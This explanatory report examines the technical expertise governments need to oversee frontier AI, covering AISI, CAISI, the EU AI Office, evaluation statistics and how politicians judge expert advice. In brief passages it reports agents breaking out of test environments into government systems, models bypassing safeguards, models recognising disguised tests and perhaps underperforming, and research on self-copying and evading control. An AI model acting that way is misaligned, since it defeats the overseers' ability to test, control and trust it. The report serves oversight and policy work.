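# Technical expertise in government for overseeing advanced AI and making long-term policy

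## What governments oversee and which bodies do it

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by finding out what the systems can do, setting requirements for the companies that build and use them, checking whether those companies comply, and responding when something goes wrong. This work is new, as the British government's AI Security Institute, which calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, was set up only in November 2023. Governments need people who understand the technology, authority over companies in other countries, and a way to make policy whose benefits may arrive after the next election.

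### Models, agents and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program does well on a huge body of text, images or other data. Nobody writes out by hand what the finished model will do, so even its developers have to test it to learn its abilities. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), contrasted frontier AI with conventional tools, which perform one specific task. The same AI model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in other people's software. This range makes oversight hard because no one can list all of a model's uses in advance.

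Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access (a "closed" model), which lets them change or withdraw the model later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model) and cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap holds, officials who find a worrying hacking ability in a closed model have perhaps half a year before people can download something comparable.

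An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment, to carry out a task over many steps. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, describes agents as having a goal, authority, and autonomy to act without human operators. That authority changes the overseer's job. With a chatbot, a person has a chance to notice a wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent may already have acted on it. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and shares passwords or confidential emails by mistake. An agent that compares offers, accepts the terms and pays within moments may also be too quick for its user to follow. The Commons committee reported bigger failures, in which agents broke out of test environments and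 entered government systems.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick an ability that concerns them, such as breaking into computer networks, and write tasks that require it. They fix which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Then they run the model on the tasks and compare its results with a benchmark such as an earlier model, a human expert or a danger threshold. Some evaluations instead measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with the system's help than without it. NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for uplift tests. Other evaluations test how a model behaves more than what it can do. The AI Security Institute studies how well safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably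 systems behave as intended, and whether they can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. If a developer gives an outside body pre-deployment access, which lets it test a model before release, a bad result can still lead to a fix or a delay. After release, the same result serves mostly as a warning, and it can only serve as a warning if the model is open-weight.

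### The work of oversight

Testing gets the most attention of any part of oversight, but in other industries it is one step in a longer process. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, draws a comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies and publishes the data. It also sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. For AI, most governments have so far built up testing but left much of the rest of this process undone.

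Setting requirements means deciding what a company has to do, for instance test a model for certain dangers before release or report serious failures. Every such requirement depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and an evaluation cannot determine that level. A test may show that a model helps a novice with some step of a cyberattack, but it is a political question whether that is too much help given the model's benefits. The Commons committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament must make such decisions. It also found that Britain had not yet defined which harms and risks from frontier AI it would accept, which leaves evaluators without an official threshold to measure against.

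Governments checking compliance get most of their information about a model from its developer. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes AI verification, a young field that checks companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. Responding to incidents is a separate task. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament dated 12 October, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that government must be able to establish quickly what went wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected. His officials were then still drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. It also wants a way to collect reports of near misses,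 which show how a system fails before anyone gets hurt.

### Three specialist bodies

This report often refers to three public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, a centre in the US Commerce Department now called CAISI, and the European Union's AI Office. Only the AI Office can compel a company to do anything, while the other two depend on the company's consent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release, research safeguards, and report their findings to ministers and allied governments. They have no legal power to make a company hand over a model and rely on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). By 2024 the institute had been unable to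 get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

Ministers have wavered on changing this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise to put the institute on a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it. The aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, and a statutory body does not necessarily have the power to give orders. In July 2025, the minister answered a parliamentary question about statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October 2026, Narayan was still describing weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. That work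 had succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models.

A bill before Parliament may change this. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a narrower purpose, to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Much will depend on those rules. A month later the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the British framework.

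The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a reform announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In autumn 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change did not alter the centre's role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the earlier list of functions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Work from before the change still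 carries the older names.

CAISI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and has published evaluations of several Chinese ones. Unlike a safety inspectorate, it also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. None of these functions gives it the power to demand a model or stop a release.

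The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. The Office therefore oversees matters that Britain and the United States leave to negotiation. Much of its work is still cooperative, such as drawing up codes of practice with leading developers and outside scientists, and supporting the national authorities that apply other parts of the Act.

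Voluntary cooperation has advantages. AISI credits its close collaborations with giving it privileged access to how companies develop their models, and a company may well speak more freely to a research partner than to an inspector who can fine it. But as the Commons committee pointed out, a company that cooperates by choice can still refuse to share a new model before release, keep an incident quiet, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about safety. The last of these is the most serious, because even if AISI had complete access to a model and concluded that it was dangerous, the developer would remain free to release it.

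### Officials, politicians and regulators

"Government" covers several kinds of people, who need different things from technical expertise. Civil servants run programmes, draft rules and advise, and they keep their posts when the party in power changes. Political appointees are chosen by an elected leader and usually leave with that leader. One example is Howard Lutnick, the presidential appointee who announced the American reform of 2025. Elected officials, such as Narayan, the member of Parliament for the Vale of Glamorgan, answer to voters. The distinction is slightly less clear in Britain, where a minister can be an unelected life peer, like Baroness Twycross, who gave Narayan's statement in the House of Lords.

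A regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce rules in a particular field. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises and supervises financial firms and takes enforcement action. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of companies that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. This approach regulates AI at the point of use, and it works best where the harm falls within one industry. No single regulator of this kind covers a model used by banks, hospitals and hackers.

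Legislatures approve public spending, question ministers and pass the laws that give regulators their powers. Their members seldom run tests or read test logs, so like ministers, they act on what others report. Broadly, specialists advise, and politicians who cannot repeat their work decide. An example is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI's directors published at the end of November 2026.

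### Knowledge, reach and time

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including the staff, money and information it has. It differs from legal power, since a statute that lets officials inspect a model achieves little if none of them can run the inspection. AISI has the opposite problem, with more than 100 technical specialists but no right of entry. Capacity also includes a government's ability to look after its own systems. Narayan reported to Parliament that officials in two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments.

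The knowledge problem is largely one of information asymmetry, meaning that the party being judged knows more than the party judging it. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which internal tests went badly and how customers use the product, and it has a commercial interest in how officials judge it. Giving officials access to this information narrows the gap only if they can understand it. Governments know some things that developers don't, mainly about who wants to misuse the technology. For example, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons.

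Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which limits the reach of every other government because those companies are outside its jurisdiction. Short political time horizons are also a problem. A government that takes precautions spends money and loses votes now, while the benefit may be an accident avoided years later, under a different government.

These problems make one another worse. Suppose a British water company wants to hand part of its network to an agent built in California. Officials do not know how the agent behaves when a sensor fails, and the developer, which may know, has no duty to tell them. Parliament could put a duty on the water company, which is within its jurisdiction, but the company cannot inspect the model either. The company could at least report near misses. Reporting would cost money this year and delay savings that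 customers would notice on their bills, so a minister facing an election has reason to put off requiring it. Without the reports, officials learn little about how the agent fails. They have no specific fault to raise with the developer, and the next minister has even less evidence to justify the cost.

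## What civil servants need to know to oversee AI

Whether a civil servant needs experience testing frontier models depends on what she has to do with the test reports she receives. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's technical work, such as designing and running an AI evaluation. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists without doing that work. A civil servant with interactional expertise in AI testing can read an evaluation's results, notice that something is missing, ask the evaluator about it and follow the answer.

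Collins tested the second kind on himself. He had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test that the journal *Nature* described in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins. One man answering a handful of questions is slight evidence, but it suggests that a person can learn to speak a field's language without learning to do its work. Collins needed years of conversation with specialists, and no short course can replace them.

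AI literacy means understanding AI well enough to use it sensibly and question its output, without having specialist skill. A literate official knows that a chatbot can invent a legal reference, so she looks the reference up. She may still not know what to ask a developer about its safety tests.

### A worked example: 50 failures in 50 trials

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, in all 50 trials. This does not show that the model cannot do the task, because a model that succeeds only occasionally can also fail 50 times in a row. The first step is to work out how high its true success rate could be.

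Call that rate p, and assume that p is the same in every trial and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing 50 times running is (1 − p)^50. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 50 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The result therefore rules out a success rate above about 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. A model with a 2% success rate would still fail all 50 attempts 36% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the developer would need 299 failures without a success, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

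This calculation accounts only for luck under the conditions of the test. If the developer's staff wrote poor prompts, or gave the model too few tools or too little time, the 5.8% bound applies only to a badly set-up model, and a patient attacker might get more out of it. If the developer left its safeguards on, the trials measured the model and the safeguards together, and somebody may find a way round the safeguards. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had shown models bypassing safeguards in ways that institutions did not fully expect.

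The simulated network may also differ from real ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. In the company's own offices, the agent lost money at first, then did much better with improved models and oversight tools. The same system went on to lose over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its success in one office did not carry over to another, and a model's reassuring failure on a simulated network may not carry over to a real one either.

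Repeated attempts also increase the risk. At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker who tries 12 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. How much this matters depends on the task. An attacker can retry a break-in with little effort and will usually know when it has worked, whereas each attempt at a biological procedure may take weeks in a laboratory.

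Lastly, if something in the prompt or the artificial network resembles a test, the model may refuse or do badly where it would succeed in real use. More trials of the same kind would not show how it behaves outside the test, even if five thousand straight failures brought the bound down to 0.06%. Someone with contributory expertise has to change the set-up and see whether the results change. An official with interactional expertise would know to ask whether anyone had done this.

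### Which jobs need which expertise

An evaluator needs contributory expertise because she has to write the tasks, draw out the model's best performance, and notice when a model failed all 50 attempts because of a broken tool rather than a lack of ability. No single person covers the whole field. In a study of how the US government could bring in experts during a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI sorts technical AI security talent into eight categories. Testing models and tracing corrupted data fall in different categories, so a government can employ excellent evaluators and still have nobody who can investigate tampered training data.

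What an inspector needs to know depends on what the law requires him to check. He can work from a checklist if he only has to confirm that a developer ran the required tests and filed a report. But to judge whether the tests were any good, he has to read the logs and probably rerun some of the trials, which takes contributory expertise in at least that kind of test. Tests of AI agents are harder to judge because the failure may lie anywhere in a long series of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, and that governments currently struggle to provide either.

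Standards writers decide how many trials a developer must run, with which tools, and what it must disclose. If a standard requires 50 trials but doesn't specify how to run them, a developer can comply by running 50 bad ones. At least one person drafting the standard therefore needs to have run evaluations and seen how they go wrong, and the others need to understand that person's objections.

A policy lawyer needs interactional expertise, and that is usually enough. Without it, she might draft a rule that a model "must be incapable" of breaking into a network. No number of failed trials can prove that, so the rule would be impossible to satisfy or, more likely, everyone would ignore its literal meaning. She could instead require developers to report the number of trials, the tools, the time allowed and the state of the safeguards, which they can do and an inspector can check.

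A procurement officer has to turn a supplier's claims into contract terms, such as a right to test the product on the department's own cases. This also takes interactional expertise, but expertise doesn't give a buyer more suppliers to choose from. A participant in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of AI in British public services, described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". The study puts Microsoft's public contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times those of the next-largest supplier.

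Senior managers choose the specialists, decide what they work on and pass their findings upwards. They can more easily delegate the testing than the judgement of whose testing to trust. According to the Institute for Law & AI, federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialist candidates quickly. These managers can put an evaluator on the interview panel if their department already has one.

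All these assignments are based on what the tasks involve, not on measurements of how well officials with different backgrounds perform. A small agency may have to give several of the roles to one person.

### What the official skills frameworks cover

Governments have written long lists of the skills their staff should have, but most of these lists are for people who build, buy or run technology for government use.

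In the United States, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, to identify the skills needed for AI-related jobs. OPM published a set of general and technical competencies in 2023. Its more recent work covers information technology staff as a whole. In *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative*, OPM director Kupor (2026) sent departments updated competencies to use in hiring and training, based on a 2024 survey in which more than 24,000 federal employees and supervisors rated the importance of 84 competencies. Such a survey gives a good picture of common work but is a weak guide to work that very few federal employees do, such as testing frontier models.

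A 2022 framework for civil servants from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, groups skills under digital planning and design, data use and governance, and digital management and execution. It also includes attitudes such as curiosity and adaptability. The framework is mainly about governments' own digital transformation, so an official who had all of these skills and attitudes would run an AI project well but might still accept the 50 failures at face value.

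The British government's digital and data capability framework goes into more detail, describing individual jobs, including data scientist and machine learning engineer, and grading the skills for each from awareness to expert. These grades slightly resemble Collins and Evans's distinction, but they measure how well someone does her own job. Questioning a developer's work is a different skill, and a good engineer may lack practice in it.

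### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal description of a competent overseer. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, member states must give the national authorities that enforce much of the Act adequate technical, financial and human resources. These authorities must have enough permanently available staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies" and expertise in data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Few individuals know all of that, so the list makes most sense as a requirement for the staff as a whole.

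The 2026 amendments left this paragraph unchanged and altered only paragraph 8 of the article, on guidance to companies. The paragraph does not define "in-depth" or specify how many staff are enough. Member states must review their needs every year and report on resources to the Commission every two years. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives for discussion and possible recommendations, and Article 70 provides for no stronger response.

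Many EU member states were slow to name the authorities they would then have to staff. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a week before the August 2025 deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted a national implementing law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the delay in establishing national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Those rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The same law puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This should shift some of the need for frontier expertise from national authorities to the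 AI Office.

Article 4, on AI literacy, did change. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the Official Journal, strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, would have gone further by removing the duty on organisations and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage them.

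Article 4 applies to public bodies because the Act's definition of a "deployer" includes a public authority that uses an AI system, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A welfare office that sorts applications with an AI tool must therefore support its staff's AI literacy. The office has this duty as a user of AI, but the authority that inspects the tool's maker needs the much deeper knowledge set out in Article 70(3), which complying with Article 4 would not provide.

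### Training officials to use AI

Courses for ordinary civil servants mostly resemble Article 4. OPM's *2026 AI Training*, which any federal agency can load into its own learning software, teaches the basics, focusing on "responsible and effective use in government settings". In Brazil, the Federal District's school of government runs a 20-hour course in five classes. Four cover AI and its applications, prompt writing, the main commercial platforms, and AI in public service, and the other covers limitations, risks and ethics.

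Such courses may well make offices faster. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports that average processing times fell by 18.2% in one Brazilian unit and by 50% in another as they adopted the method behind the course. The figures come from the government's official case-tracking system. However, Gomes devised the method, taught the course and managed both units, and comparing a unit with its own previous year cannot separate the effect of the training from that of other changes. In any case, the study measured output, and a civil servant can draft reports twice as fast with a chatbot without knowing anything about how its developer tested it.

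Using AI and overseeing it are different skills because users and overseers look at different evidence. A user can check an answer against the case file, but an overseer has to judge what a model might do in situations that nobody has tried, often from the developer's own account. Everyday use can even mislead an overseer. Like the developer with 50 failures, an official who has had 50 good answers from a chatbot can rule out an error rate above 5.8% at 95% confidence, but the rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

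Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed a course on frontier AI that, according to GovInsider, has been in high demand and has reached over 400 civil servants. The British civil service employs more than half a million people, so the course has reached fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the others do not need it, and the figure does not show how many AI policy officials have taken it.

Broader British figures are mainly about AI adoption. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, and 70% of respondents described skills as a barrier to adoption. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the Local Government Association that 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI, which produces text and images.

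Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists between June and August 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They found participants through existing contacts, then asked those people to suggest others. Insufficient workforce readiness was one of five challenges they identified. Participants also described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, even though national guidance had, since 2024, prohibited civil servants from entering personal data. A sample like this can show that a problem exists and how people explain it, but not how many councils have it. The interviews do suggest that even basic AI literacy is uneven, and that issuing guidance has not been enough to change this.

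Internationally, governments seem to be weaker at specialist work than at creating institutions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical safety and evaluation and on verifying compliance. Public documents show more clearly that an institute exists than what its staff can do, so the assessment may miss expertise that governments do not advertise, or overrate countries that have announced a great deal.

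### Confidence and critical thinking

Some officials responsible for training think technical skill gets too much attention. *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders* (Horton, 2026) describes a British conference panel in April 2026, where Claudia Lundie of the Home Office said that AI literacy "is about confidence" and knowing which questions to ask. She thought leaders should become "effective owners" of AI systems and need not be technical experts. Gemma Elsworth of the Department for Work and Pensions described a "T-shaped" need, with broad awareness for everyone and deeper knowledge in specialist teams.

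This is surely right for the great majority of civil servants, who will use AI but never inspect a developer, and for whom details about a particular model go out of date within months. Confidence also has some value in oversight, because an official who spots a gap in a developer's report has to be willing to point it out to people who know more than she does. But the panel was discussing how departments adopt AI, and its argument is weaker when applied to overseeing the companies that make it.

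Officials need some knowledge of AI testing to think critically about it. A sharp official without that knowledge would ask whether 50 trials were enough, since the same question arises with medicines or opinion polls. She would be much less likely to ask which tools the model had, or whether it could have recognised the test, because she would not know that these affect the result. Being confident without this knowledge could make matters worse if it led her to approve the report sooner. Elsworth's T-shape can meet this need if the specialist teams include people who can examine outside developers as well as people who build the department's own systems.

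Departments could find out how much their officials already know with fairly little effort. They could give the 50-trial report to the officials who would receive a real one, and record the questions those officials ask.

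## What elected officials need in order to judge expert advice

Elected officials often have to choose between specialists whose work they cannot check. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Some of the experts' statements are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot assess their truth. He proposed five kinds of evidence that the novice can still use: the experts' arguments against each other, how many other experts agree with each, other people's appraisals of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

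A civil servant who works on AI for years can acquire enough interactional expertise to question a specialist closely. A prime minister has to handle AI alongside issues such as budgets and hospital strikes, and so depends much more on Goldman's indirect evidence.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, received a four-page letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. The directors wrote that the techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, and to catch them when they don't, "have significant limitations". They said there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also warned that AI companies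 were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this last point.

The next day Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees. He read out two passages and promised to publish the letter that afternoon, so the MPs had to question him about a document they had not read.

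The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that he also added a remark of his own. After finishing a quotation about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, he said this prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the AI Security Institute's letter. The institute's *Technical primer* from the same day is more cautious, noting that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Anyone can compare a speech with the document behind it, and here doing so separates the specialists' judgement from the politician's.

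An MP could also find out who produced each figure. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, OpenAI supplied the estimate that each of its researchers directs AI agents doing nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day. Anthropic supplied the figure that AI leads 26% of its research and development. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated how much faster models are improving. AISI found in its own tests that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. The MP cannot repeat any of this work, but she can give AISI's measurements more weight than a company's description of itself.

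### Testing the letter with Goldman's evidence

A novice can listen to two experts argue and notice whether one answers the other's objections. Goldman thought this could provide some indirect evidence, but quick and confident answers may come from practice at debating. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set up such a confrontation on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that led them to leave. The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials.

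AISI's central claim is that evidence is missing, which suits this method fairly well. MPs cannot judge whether a safety technique will work on a future model, but they can ask each company for its best evidence that it will. AISI can then respond to any evidence the companies produce. If they produce none, MPs have some reason to believe AISI's claim, even without understanding the techniques.

Agreement among experts is only useful if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an MP thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes a certain expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. An endorsement from a second, equally good expert who examined the question independently would multiply the odds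 by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or not, so the probability stays at 80%.

Several sources supported the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but much of their support came from the same investigation. METR studied internal data and documents that Anthropic provided. According to a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), METR found that the company's models were probably improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. AISI cited METR's estimate, and Anthropic broadly agreed with it. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".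 She works at METR, but she had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report. An MP who treated METR, AISI, Anthropic and Cotra as four independent sources would be much too confident in the claim.

Other specialists have been more divided. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records where participants in a July 2025 workshop agreed and disagreed about how far such automation could go. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement that September. Both predate METR's findings, so officials could usefully ask the sceptics whether they have changed their minds. Their disagreement is also about the speed of progress, so someone who expects slow progress can still agree with AISI that nobody has shown today's safety techniques to be adequate for stronger models.

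A novice who relies on credentials and other experts' appraisals still has to decide whose appraisal to trust. AISI does well by these measures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its testing tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. This is good evidence that AISI's staff can test models, but weaker evidence that they can predict how safety techniques will work on models that don't exist yet, a different skill in which nobody has a recognised qualification.

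Politicians are probably best placed to judge interests, because they deal with lobbying all the time. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards were in place, a question that required no technical knowledge.

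A conflict of interest is harder to interpret, since someone who has one may still be right. AISI gains importance when ministers worry about AI, which is a reason for some caution about its warnings. But it also depends on the companies' goodwill, and a worrying letter could lead them to restrict its access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had reported in September that both companies might keep new models from the institute.

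The companies' interests are also mixed. Burnham told MPs that people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, had called for intervention. A company that asks for limits on its own business is more believable than one that opposes them, but it may also hope for rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

Track records are potentially the strongest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction that she could never have made. In his example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but she can look up on the day to see whether it happens. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. However, those faults already existed, and the letter is about future ones. De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might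 come only after it had begun, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). In that case, officials could not check the prediction in time to decide which experts to trust.

A government could make expert advice easier to judge by asking its advisers for small predictions with dates. For example, AISI and the developers could each predict in writing how often the next major model will recognise a disguised test, or how many days AISI will need to break its safeguards. After a year or two, a minister with no technical training could see whose predictions had been more accurate. A better record would still not prove that an adviser was right about much more capable systems.

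### What Burnham and the MPs could check

Burnham could compare sources before he spoke. According to Self, he had talked on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and pressed both on what they were seeing in their research. This was sensible, though both men run companies with an interest in his decisions.

He could also have examined one of his own statistics. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre is part of his government, so he could have asked how it decides that an attack was AI-assisted, whether it had changed its definition, and whether publicity had made victims more likely to suspect AI.

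MPs have less access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask what its redactions to METR's report were based on, and three days later he asked Burnham about them. White replied to the letter on 4 December that the company had removed commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, and it accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

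Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since parliamentary committees are badly suited to keeping trade secrets. But because of the redactions, MPs have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

Goldman's criteria describe how a careful novice would reason. Experiments give some idea of how politicians and officials use evidence in practice.

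The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and moved their beliefs towards the findings. In the second, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were then 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than the others.

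For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly assigned members of a US state legislature to receive briefings about bills, and those who received a briefing were more likely to cosponsor the bill. He later found that legislators also took cues from colleagues who had received briefings. This makes briefings more effective, but it means 20 legislators who hold the same opinion may have got it from one briefing.

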